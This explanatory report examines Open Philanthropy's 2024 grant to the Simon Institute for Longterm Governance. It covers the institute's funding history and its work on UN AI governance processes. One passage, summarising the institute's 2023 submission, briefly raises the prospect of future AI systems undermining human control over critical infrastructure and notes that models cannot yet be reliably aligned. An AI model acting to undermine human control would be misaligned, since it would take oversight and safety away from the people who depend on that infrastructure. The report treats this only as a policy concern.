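# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance

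## What is the Simon Institute, and which UN processes does it try to inform?

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is a think tank in Geneva that works with diplomats and UN officials on the governance of advanced AI. In 2024 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, recommended a two-year grant of $1,461,194 for the institute.

Open Philanthropy looks for causes and projects it thinks are worth supporting, and donors supply the money. Most of it comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In the press release, Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the change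 to its growing work with other donors and said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded work on AI safety since 2015. In an essay on the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) acknowledged that some goals, such as reducing the chance of a global catastrophe, are so hard to measure that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for individual grants are not very informative. For these goals, it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons. The grant to the Simon Institute, which Open Philanthropy filed under potential risks from advanced AI, seems to be such a case.

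### The founding idea

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer announced the institute in March 2021. They had met in 2014 while studying international relations, and in 2015 they founded EA Geneva, a local group of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. "Longterm" refers to longtermism, the view, common in that movement, that present decisions should give great weight to the interests of future generations. "Simon" refers to Herbert Simon (1916–2001), the economist, political scientist and AI pioneer who formalised bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions under cognitive limits. The founders thought international officials had plenty of information but too little capacity to use it.

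In *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)*, Stauffer and Seifert (2021) laid out their theory of change. They argued that humanity has to foresee and reduce global catastrophic risks for civilisation to flourish over the long term, and that policymaking in governments and international organisations is the most influential way to coordinate on this. Policymaking needed four improvements: public narratives that include future generations, institutions that take their interests into account, policy agendas that cover unlikely but extreme events, and officials who reason better under uncertainty, urgency and disagreement. The institute would work on the last of these to build the capacity to pursue the other three.

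*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a UN briefing note, defines an existential risk as an event that could, directly or indirectly, cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. A global catastrophic risk is less severe. It could kill at least a tenth of the world's population or alter humanity's future course, but recovery remains possible. The note acknowledges that the 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary. It estimates that COVID-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population, a hundredth of that threshold.

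The institute planned to act as an intermediary between officials and researchers who study catastrophic risk. It would train the officials, introduce them to the researchers, and explain to the researchers how the UN works. Geneva suited this plan because almost every country has a diplomatic mission there, and because other longtermist policy groups worked mainly on national policy in the US and UK. The founders also ruled out policy recommendations and advocacy campaigns for the foreseeable future. They argued that a newcomer has to earn a reputation inside policy networks before anyone will listen to its proposals, and that public attention can backfire on an organisation too small to handle it.

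A reader of the announcement, writing as MichaelA, noted that the institute could also make quiet, specific recommendations to a few officials, an option between public campaigning and pure capacity-building. MichaelA also suggested that important opportunities might close while the institute was still building relationships. Seifert accepted the first point and said that such targeted advocacy was part of building capacity. He also cited research, mostly from the US, in which an advocacy campaign's success correlated with the advocate's connections and knowledge of institutions but not with the campaign's budget. On urgency, he wrote that the institute could do little about a catastrophe that came very soon, and that he expected most of its impact 5 to 20 years later. The founders also planned a review after 24 months, when the governing board would judge whether the institute had shown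 early signs of value and would have full power to close it.

### Work before AI

The Simon Institute's first year produced mainly events rather than policy. In its 2022 review of that year, the institute described a two-day online workshop with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. About 30 people attended, half of them existential risk researchers and half people who work on risk management in international organisations. Afterwards, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations, said they wanted to understand global catastrophic risk better. Both published a report with the institute and the Cambridge centre in 2023. The workshop may have led to that partnership, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

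The institute also held a dinner in November 2021 for biosecurity researchers and senior delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It spent $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time, and reported that a grantmaker in the field would have paid about $50,000 for the event. That figure reflects how much one funder valued the access and isn't evidence that the dinner affected the convention. A tabletop exercise on pandemic preparedness was less successful because it required too much time from busy diplomats, many of whom would have needed security clearance to take part.

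An anonymous commenter on the review raised two doubts that apply equally to the later AI work. The commenter suspected that the UN mattered little, noting that the US and Russia negotiated the New START nuclear arms treaty outside it. The commenter also found the institute's own contribution hard to separate from its partners', because it mostly worked in collaborations. The commenter still thought a grant made sense as a gamble on a large but uncertain benefit.

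Two publications from 2023 brought the institute's subject into UN documents. One was UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a 61-page thematic study for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, the UN agreement on reducing disaster risk between 2015 and 2030. The study, which covers biotechnology and AI, argues that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits, that this is no longer true, and that existential risk falls within the framework's scope. UNDRR lists only itself as the source of the study. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile on a digital policy site, attributes the study to the institute and calls it the first UN report on its subject. The profile reads as the institute's own account.

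Authorship is clearer for the hazards report, which names both founders among its seven authors. Stauffer and colleagues started from a UN catalogue of 302 hazards and asked which of them could escalate into a global catastrophe. They reviewed the literature, surveyed experts from groups with links to UNDRR, used 254 of the responses, and held two rounds of consultation. They identified ten hazards, including pandemics, nuclear winter, volcanic gases, antimicrobial resistance and international armed conflict. AI was not one of the ten, because the catalogue did not appear to include any AI-related hazards. They added AI separately, alongside climate change, as a process that can create or amplify other hazards. The institute paid for the literature review and the survey, so the report was a joint project that it helped to finance rather than an ordinary UN commission.

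### The turn to AI

In 2022 the institute chose to work on risk in general. It wrote in its first-year review that a focus on particular threats would fit international discussion less well and might make it look partisan. In 2023 it narrowed its work to AI. The only reason given in its Digital Watch profile is that the institute recognised AI as "one of the most consequential technologies of our time". The profile does not explain why the institute set aside its earlier concern about looking partisan.

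The institute's focus has changed, and its funders' descriptions of the grant reflect both the old and the new one. Open Philanthropy's page describes a think tank that works to mitigate global catastrophic risks through multilateral governance. Good Ventures' entry for the same grant describes a think tank for international cooperation on governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The institute also dropped its rule against making policy recommendations. It now comments on draft UN texts and advises on the design of UN bodies, as well as training diplomats.

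The institute kept its early focus on the UN's reform agenda, which it saw as its best opportunity. *Our Common Agenda*, Secretary-General António Guterres's 2021 report on the future of international cooperation, brought existential risk into UN language. The institute credited this partly to the philosopher Toby Ord and to staff of two other organisations, who had personal contacts in Guterres's office. It planned to work on the reform agenda until the Summit of the Future, which the UN had scheduled for September 2023. The summit took place a year late, and governments used it to launch the UN's present work on AI.

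### The UN bodies and their powers

The UN bodies and agreements that the institute tries to inform can gather evidence, give governments a regular place to talk, and supply wording that governments may later choose to adopt. None of them can bind a state or a company, so they can't require a parliament to pass a law or an AI developer to submit a model for testing. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to governments, except on the UN's internal affairs.

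The sequence begins with the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its job was to analyse AI and make recommendations on its international governance. It could propose new institutions, but only member states could create them. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one in September 2024.

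On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI, as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. In the compact, member states decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly set the terms for both eleven months later in resolution A/RES/79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI, provides secretariat support only "within existing resources", and encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public.

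The Scientific Panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution and no UN employees. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's main product is an annual summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The resolution requires this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments what the evidence shows about a danger but has no mandate to tell them which policy to adopt.

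The UN's AI panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, with a comprehensive one to follow in 2027. According to the United Nations (2026), the preliminary report's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. Whether governments act on such findings depends on whether they trust the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies of this kind need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and decline when they lose the balance between the two.

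The Global Dialogue is the panel's political counterpart, an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups hear the panel's report, compare practices and discuss subjects ranging from safe AI systems to human rights and the shortage of computing power in poorer countries. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary, but participants do not negotiate a treaty.

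The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of non-binding "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one of them was that gaps in infrastructure, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.

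The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a somewhat stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Member states may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

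## How much did Open Philanthropy give, and how much of the institute's money was it?

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,461,194 to the Simon Institute over two years, or about $730,600 a year. It is the institute's largest known grant and makes up about 43 per cent of the money from the five large grants on public record since 2022. Its share of the institute's whole budget is unknown, because the institute does not seem to publish annual accounts.

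### The terms of the grant

The grant probably dates from April 2024. A copy of Open Philanthropy's page on a University of Michigan research project, archived on 17 May 2024, already lists it among related grants. The same list includes a grant to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Good Ventures' page on that grant gives April 2024 as the award date.

Good Ventures lists the Simon Institute's grant on its own site, which suggests that it supplied the money. Neither funder mentions earlier support for the institute, though they did mention earlier support for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which had received money in January 2024. The Simon Institute's grant was therefore probably its first from Open Philanthropy.

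The funders describe the institute differently, but this looks like a change in standard wording rather than in what the grant was for, since both entries give the same amount, length and purpose. Open Philanthropy's mention of "agency for present and future generations" is close to the founders' language of 2021, while Good Ventures' description matches the one on the Effective Altruism Forum almost word for word.

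Open Philanthropy listed the Simon Institute grant under potential risks from advanced AI. It had a separate category for building capacity on global catastrophic risks, which it used at around the same time for fellowships and career advice. It therefore seems to have backed the institute as an AI organisation, even though it described the institute's mission more broadly.

Open Philanthropy's three-sentence public explanation includes no targets and no reasons for choosing the institute, though the two organizations may have agreed on goals in private. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an evaluation since.

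General support funds an organisation's work as a whole, so the institute's leaders decide how to spend it. They can use it for salaries, rent or training for diplomats, and change their plans when the UN's timetable changes. By contrast, the Michigan grant of $100,000 was for one professor's research on controlling and supervising AI systems. The drawback of general support is that outsiders can't trace a particular workshop or paper to Open Philanthropy's money, because it mixes with the organisation's other income.

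The institute had already turned to AI in 2023, so this grant did not pay for the change. The prospect of such funding could still have encouraged it. In 2022 the institute planned to hire AI governance specialists only if it raised far more money than it had, and by 2024 several large donors were paying for that kind of work. No public document establishes whether the prospect of funding influenced the founders.

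### The difficult first year

The Simon Institute struggled to raise money at first. In its review of the year to spring 2022, it reported income of about CHF 144,000 ($156,000). It had sent six proposals requesting a total of about $600,000 to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within the effective altruism movement. The funds granted $46,000, or about 8 per cent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors, rejected a separate application without comment. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, found the institute promising but thought its track record was too short to recommend it.

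The institute said the funders worried mainly about accidental harm, because the founders had ambitious, public-facing plans and little record of policy work that took such risks into account. The institute itself said its work might confuse important concepts, put off allies or steer them towards unimportant work. Its legal form also concerned funders, who found an organisation harder to assess than two individuals, lacked the capacity to vet everyone involved, and feared that a failing organisation would be harder to shut down.

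The EA Infrastructure Fund decided to fund a minimal version of the institute and evaluate it after March 2022, when there would be better evidence. In return, the institute agreed not to seek other grants above CHF 100,000 until then. Its first-year income was therefore low because of this agreement as well as the refusals.

The institute thought the worry about harm was overstated. It reported that people experienced in international policy did not consider its work particularly risky, and that the concern came mostly from people who knew the UN less well. It also argued that a shortage of money was itself a risk, because a tiny staff could not respond to a crisis. The institute's account does not include the funders' own reasoning, so it is hard to judge how well it answered them.

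The anonymous commenter who doubted the UN's importance read the episode as a sign that EA Funds did not trust the founders' judgement, and was unsure that the review would change this. They also wanted an estimate of how much the UN's reform agenda would improve if the institute received $4 million. As an example of what was missing, they sketched a model in which the institute's work affected foreign aid through the UN's development goals, but they expected the model to be wrong. The exchange shows that donors in 2022 had little evidence for judging how much the institute was worth.

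Private donors also gave about CHF 68,000. The Swiss government signed an agreement for CHF 50,000 towards a project on governing existential risk, led by Igor Linkov, a member of the institute's board. The Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which connects researchers with international organisations, agreed to pay CHF 30,000 for work on the pandemic exercise. Together with the EA Funds money, these sums come to about CHF 190,000. That is more than the institute said it had received, most likely because it had not yet been paid in full under the two project agreements.

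This paid for very little staff time. Seifert was the only full-time employee, with a salary guaranteed until June 2022. Stauffer gave the institute at most 60 per cent of a working week while he earned his living at the University of Geneva. One reader suggested that a fast-moving donor could promise enough money for Stauffer to leave that job, and the institute replied that it was already talking to a possible donor.

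The founders published three budgets. The smallest, about $650,000, would let both of them work full-time for two years. The second, about $4.3 million, would pay for a team working on the UN's reform agenda until 2025. The largest, about $8.6 million, would also let them hire specialists in biosecurity and AI governance.

### Larger grants from 2022

By July 2022 the institute had received $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Effective Altruism Forum. The total, about $1.2 million, was nearly eight times its first-year income and well above the smallest of its three budgets.

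The larger sum, from the Future Fund, is less certain. The fund was a philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, which dates from four months before the collapse, uses the word "received", but its edit history shows only that a contributor added the figure that summer. It is unclear whether the Future Fund paid the full amount and whether the institute was able to keep it.

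Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, made two more grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both for general support. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $364,000 for the institute, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $400,000.

To set these amounts, the fund has twelve evaluators in each round estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. They revise their estimates as they discuss them. Tallinn then specifies how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, and software combines all of this into proposed grants, which he can adjust. Six of the evaluators work on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track.

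The main track provided $344,000 of the institute's 2024 grant and all of its 2025 grant. The remaining $20,000 in 2024 came from a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates. The institute received nothing from the fairness and freedom tracks in either year. In 2025, many applicants accepted some of their money as a matching pledge, which they could claim only by raising funds elsewhere, but the institute's entry shows no such condition.

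After the 2024 round, the fund also included the institute in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, its list for other donors. So the fund thought the institute could use more money even with Open Philanthropy's grant.

| Year | Funder | Amount | Status or terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $820,000 | Full payment unconfirmed |
| 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Over $380,000 | Reported as received |
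| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1,461,194 | General support over two years |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $364,000 | General support, recommended |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | General support, recommended |

### Open Philanthropy's share

The five grants total about $3.43 million, of which Open Philanthropy's is 43 per cent. Without the FTX money, the share rises to 56 per cent. Open Philanthropy's grant is 66 per cent of the $2.23 million listed for 2024 and 2025.

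These are shares of the known large grants, not of the institute's budget. They exclude small donations, government contracts and any large gift that the donor did not announce, which would lower Open Philanthropy's real share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns in both announcements that some recommended grants may fall through for logistical reasons. If a grant to the institute did, Open Philanthropy's share would be higher. The forum's current entry on the institute links to a lifetime fundraising history, but without accounts there is no total to compare the grant with.

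In their 2022 budget, the founders put the cost of two people for two years at about $650,000. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's grant would pay for four or five people over the same period. Salaries and other costs have probably changed since, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests the grant could support a small team in an organisation that had one full-time employee two years earlier.

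The institute also depended on only a few large donors. With FTX gone, all the large grants on record for 2024 and 2025 came from Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. Tallinn's 2025 grant was a little over half of what Open Philanthropy gave per year, so he would have had to nearly triple it to replace Open Philanthropy's money.

### Comparison with other grants

The grant was fairly large for Open Philanthropy's AI work at the time. It is the third largest of seven grants for risks from advanced AI in one portion of Open Philanthropy's grant list from the period. The two larger grants were $2.9 million for FutureHouse, to develop tests of AI in biology research, and $2.5 million for fellowships and research at the RAND Corporation, a large US research organisation. The smallest was $45,000. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which also works on AI policy, got $110,000.

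The Safe AI Forum is a closer comparison because it promotes international cooperation on AI safety. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants for its AI policy work, totaling $1,167,513, or about four-fifths of the Simon Institute's grant. Tallinn, by contrast, favored the Safe AI Forum. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $580,000 for it and $364,000 for the Simon Institute.

In April 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which studies international governance among other subjects, received $828,049 for salaries and other running costs, less than the Simon Institute received. In 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $11,510,081 in general support over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, an online database entry that reproduces the funder's text. That is about $5.8 million a year, nearly eight times the Simon Institute's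 annual amount.

The organisations differ in size, salaries and subject, so these figures cannot be used to rank their value. The figures do show that Open Philanthropy was willing to increase its funding of an AI policy think tank many times over after a smaller grant, while its support for the Simon Institute stayed much smaller.

### Was the grant renewed?

The two years probably ended around April 2026. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a renewal under Open Philanthropy's old name or its new one, Coefficient Giving. This is weak evidence that the funding stopped, because grantmakers often announce grants months after they make them, and the institute may have spread the original money over a longer period.

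The Survival and Flourishing Fund could be another source of income for the Simon Institute. The fund has announced a 2026 round and expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities. It is unclear whether the institute applied or received anything.

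## What has the institute done on the UN's AI processes?

The Simon Institute has commented on UN texts, trained diplomats and advised on how to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Its 2023 submission to the Global Digital Compact came before Open Philanthropy's grant, but most of the other work seems to fall within the grant's two years, roughly April 2024 to April 2026. The submission is the best documented of these activities. The main source for the later work is the institute's profile on Digital Watch, which lists many activities but gives few dates.

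### The 2023 submission to the compact

Before governments drafted the compact, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy invited organisations to propose what should go into it. The Simon Institute's submission, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, says the institute chose to write about AI governance because of discussions at three workshops it held over six months on "future-proofing the UN". The participants were academics, national delegates, international civil servants, and people from companies and civil society. The institute then read the submissions that other organisations had made by 31 January 2023, so that its own would add to them rather than repeat them.

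One of the three workshops was probably the one Digital Watch lists for January 2023, which has a similar title. It also covered biotechnology, technical standards and the use of forecasting in the UN's development goals, so AI was still one topic among several.

The institute focused on foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many purposes, and gave ChatGPT as an example. It argued that developers grow these models more than they design them. More computing power brings new abilities, but nobody can predict which ones, and even the engineers cannot explain how a model reaches its conclusions. As a result, nobody can reliably make the models act in line with human values, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem.

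The institute went on to argue that very different worries about AI have the same causes. These worries included bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations, inequality and the possibility that future systems could undermine human control over critical infrastructure. It traced them all to developers' lack of accountability and a shortage of interpretability tools, which help people work out what happens inside a model. If that is right, people who care about present harms and people who fear a catastrophe can support the same measures.

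This argument was useful to an organisation that needed allies outside longtermism, but it applies to some harms better than others. Better interpretability would not stop a government from using a well-understood face recognition system to watch its citizens. Inequality depends heavily on who owns the technology and who can afford it.

The institute made four recommendations:

- **UN expertise.** The institute thought the UN knew too little about the technical causes of AI's risks, because companies and universities employ almost all the experts. It proposed scholarships for experts from low- and middle-income countries to visit AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London. It also wanted the planned UN Futures Lab to hire people who forecast AI's capabilities, and suggested assemblies of ordinary citizens to supplement a UN board of AI experts.
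- **A forum for AI auditors.** Independent auditors can test an AI system before and after its release, but most of them work in the US and the UK. The institute proposed an international forum to coordinate them, like the one in which the International Atomic Energy Agency brings nuclear regulators together.
- **Incident sharing.** Countries and companies would report harm caused by AI in a common format and make the reports public. The institute wanted special attention for poorer countries, where incidents often go unreported, and whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI.
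- **Compatible safety standards.** Bodies that write international technical standards, such as ISO and IEC, would develop safety standards for AI. These could differ between countries with different values, as long as they worked together and did not encourage a race to the bottom.

These modest proposals would not limit what a company may build, and the institute did not ask for a treaty. It also stressed that well-aligned AI could greatly help economic development, which matters to the many UN members whose first concern is access to the technology.

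Two details are weak. The institute called audits a "win-win" because companies are eager to prove they can be trusted, but it gave no evidence for this, and a company may welcome only the audits it expects to pass. It also described Constitutional AI, a method of the AI company Anthropic, as "a set of hard-coded rules". Anthropic actually uses written principles to train the model, which may still fail to follow them. The mistake is small, but it matters because the institute was offering the UN its technical understanding.

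The submission ends with a list of people the institute had consulted. The institute had brought AI safety experts to Geneva, talked to human rights groups and a member of the UN's humanitarian office, interviewed people from standards bodies, held a workshop with the UN Development Programme, and advised on the design of the Futures Lab. So it had working contacts in the UN system at least a year before Open Philanthropy's grant.

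### Comments on the drafts in 2024

Governments began work on the first full text, known as the zero draft, in spring 2024, and the institute wrote a seven-page response. Sebastian Schmidt (2024) summarised the response on the Effective Altruism Forum on 27 April, in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy made its grant that month, so the institute probably wrote the response before it could spend any of the money.

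According to Schmidt, who thought the response excellent, the institute liked the draft's ambition. The draft proposed four new bodies or mechanisms instead of vague principles, and it also strengthened existing ones, which would reduce overlap. The institute saw four gaps:

- The draft treated AI as a single technology. The institute wanted it to separate narrow systems from advanced ones, so that governments could share the benefits of AI widely while taking more care over safety.
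- It set no red lines, meaning thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable.
- It did not acknowledge how much developing countries contribute to the AI supply chain.
- It did not settle where and how governments would make decisions about AI together.

The first point continues from the 2023 submission, which also singled out the most advanced models. The last point is new. In 2023 the institute mostly proposed programmes and standards that existing UN bodies could run, but by 2024 it was asking which institution should have the authority to decide. This question is harder for the UN because any answer gives some governments more influence than others.

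The institute kept responding to new versions of the compact throughout 2024, according to its Digital Watch profile. The profile does not specify which versions or what changes the institute wanted. If the institute commented on every major draft, most of that work fell within the grant period, since governments adopted the compact in September.

The institute was one of many contributors to the compact. Schmidt counted hundreds of contributions, including some from China, Microsoft and private individuals.

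Both founders also contributed to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which discussed how countries with different interests and values could assess the dangers of AI together. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published the paper on 27 August 2024, while governments were negotiating this subject. Less than a month later, governments adopted the compact, which included a plan for the Scientific Panel. The paper has 24 authors, so it is weak evidence of what the institute itself thought.

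### The Advisory Body

There is no clear sign that the institute worked with the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that first recommended the panel and the dialogue. The obvious opportunity was the consultation on the body's interim report. eTrade for all's *Interim Report* describes an online form, open to individuals and organisations until 31 March 2024, and says the body "may" consider the responses. No submission from the Simon Institute seems to be public, but one may exist, because the body did not commit to publishing the responses.

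The institute's profile on Digital Watch lists the compact, the panel and the dialogue, but not the Advisory Body. An organisation that had advised the body would have had good reason to include it. The institute may have met some of the body's members informally, since both belonged to the same small circle, but that is a guess.

### The design of the panel and the dialogue

The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gave governments a starting point. It proposed a panel of unpaid specialists from many disciplines, who would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly summaries on how AI could help with the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new dangers emerged. It also proposed a policy dialogue twice a year, with one meeting focused on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments could use these meetings to discuss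 the panel's reports and voluntarily share information about serious incidents.

The compact left governments to agree later on what the two bodies would cover, what they would do and who would run them. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls the process "arduous". Governments met on 17 January and 19 February 2025, and outside organisations had their own session on 18 February, according to the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

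All of the institute's work on these questions falls within the grant period. Digital Watch reports that the institute made recommendations on the design of the panel and the dialogue during 2025 and wrote a report on "structural considerations" for them. The profile does not include the details of these proposals, such as what the institute wanted on membership, the panel's mandate or the link between the two.

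The institute's broader aims are clearer from *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, an undated page for an event in San Francisco. The institute wrote there that its main focus until September 2025 was a panel that could quickly build consensus on new capabilities and risks, support an evidence-based dialogue, and win the backing of both the US and China.

Each aim has a fairly direct consequence for the design. To work quickly, the panel needs a mandate to report more than once a year, or at least to publish short updates when something important happens. An evidence-based dialogue needs a fixed slot for the panel's findings. Support from the US and China depends partly on who sits on the panel, because neither government is likely to trust a panel it thinks the other controls. These are inferences from the institute's aims, and its report may have recommended something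 different.

Speed and political backing are also hard to combine. The Advisory Body named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model. Governments approve the summaries of that panel's reports line by line, which takes a long time but makes it harder for them to reject the findings later. AI changes much faster than the climate, so a panel that copied this procedure could describe systems that companies had already replaced. Leaving governments out could let a panel publish sooner, but they might ignore it.

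The institute also held workshops for negotiators working on the two bodies. The diplomats whom governments send to these talks may cover several other subjects, and few have a technical background. A workshop can show them how other scientific bodies choose their members or write their reports. It also gives the organiser a chance to steer them towards its own preferences. Digital Watch does not specify how many workshops there were or which governments took part.

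Some of the work was private. According to the profile, the institute gives individual policymakers tailored advice. This fits the quiet, targeted advocacy that Seifert endorsed in 2021, and it may be the institute's most valuable work. Outsiders have almost no way to assess it, since neither the institute nor the policymakers have much reason to publish the advice.

Little is public about the institute's UN work after September 2025. Its role at the first Global Dialogue, held in the institute's home city in July 2026, is unknown. A short account of that week by IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, mentions neither the institute nor any other think tank. The grant's two years had probably ended by then, so even a prominent role would not clearly count as work that Open Philanthropy paid for.

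### Training for diplomats

Of the institute's work, training is closest to its founding idea. Digital Watch lists a three-part series of briefings on AI governance for countries' UN missions in Geneva, and training courses in English and French for missions in New York. The French courses matter because French is the working language of many African diplomats. The institute also gives talks and courses on request.

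Some sessions were live demonstrations of what AI systems can do. These can correct a diplomat's understanding of AI faster than a written briefing, particularly if the diplomat has used only a basic chatbot. They also go out of date quickly, so a demonstration from 2024 would be a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

Other sessions covered compute governance and benefit-sharing, two subjects on which rich and poor countries often disagree. Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development. Controlling chips is practical because few companies make the most advanced ones and regulators can count them. Benefit-sharing means giving countries without leading AI companies a share of the gains, for instance through cheaper access to models or computing power. The two can conflict, because a rule that keeps chips away from dangerous projects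 may also keep them away from a university in a developing country. A diplomat who understands both can more easily notice when a proposal for one would damage the other.

The profile gives no attendance figures, so it is unclear how many governments the Geneva briefings reached. It also omits the dates of most sessions. The workshops on the panel and the dialogue must have taken place after the Advisory Body proposed the two bodies, and so during the grant, but some of the general courses may be older. A September 2023 workshop with the UN Futures Lab Network, where participants discussed how new technologies might develop, certainly came before the grant.

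The training's lasting effects would be hard to measure even with good attendance records, because diplomats usually move to a new post after a few years, often one unrelated to AI. The institute therefore has to keep training new people just to maintain the same level of knowledge.

### Work on China and the United States

While it worked on the panel, the institute was also "exploring projects" on mediation between the US and China, it wrote on the page for *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*. It argued that export controls help to contain what it called authoritarian AI capabilities, but that the West also needs diplomacy. It said the US in particular has too few diplomats to explain its actions, which causes misunderstandings with rivals and allies. An independent organisation in Geneva with contacts in many governments could help to fill the gap.

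A second page, the GenAI Collective's *Behind the Scenes of Global AI Diplomacy*, makes the stronger claim that the institute is "facilitating direct discussions with China on governance and cooperation". The GenAI Collective is a community of people who work in AI, and it wrote the page to attract guests to drinks with the founders in Washington. Neither page has a date. According to the San Francisco page, the team would travel on to Washington that weekend, so both events may belong to the same trip. If so, the difference between "exploring" and "facilitating" is more likely to come from the host's enthusiasm than from any progress between the two events.

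Neither page names a Chinese official or organisation, or gives a date or result for any discussion. This could be because the talks were confidential or because they never got far, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

The plan also puts the institute's other work at risk. The San Francisco page praises its "neutral facilitation" of UN talks, but a few paragraphs later presents its diplomacy as part of a Western effort to keep authoritarian AI in check. The second message may have suited an American audience, but a Chinese diplomat who read it could reasonably doubt that the institute was neutral. The institute needed that trust both for mediation and for a panel that China would support.

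In San Francisco, 39 people attended the institute's event. Its topics included the funding available for this kind of work, so the institute may have been looking for new donors while Open Philanthropy's grant was running.

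## What evidence is there that the work influenced UN decisions?

The Simon Institute clearly had access to UN officials and diplomats. There is only weak evidence that these officials and diplomats used its advice on AI, and no public evidence that the advice changed a UN text or the design of a UN body. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a diplomat can attend a workshop and ignore it, or take the advice and fail to persuade other governments. Crediting Open Philanthropy's grant with a result would also require showing that the institute couldn't have done the same work without the money.

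### Access to officials and use of the advice

The best evidence that the Simon Institute had access to the UN comes from its work outside AI. UNDRR put its name on the 2023 hazards report alongside the names of the institute's founders. The institute also wrote in its 2022 review that the Secretary-General's office had asked it to contribute to *Our Common Agenda*, and that it had built a database of 270 key contacts.

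The main testimony about the AI work is the institute's profile on Digital Watch, which says the institute "supported actors working on" the compact, the panel and the dialogue but names no official or delegation and cites no change in wording. The praise on the pages for the institute's events in San Francisco and Washington is even weaker evidence, because those pages were meant to attract guests.

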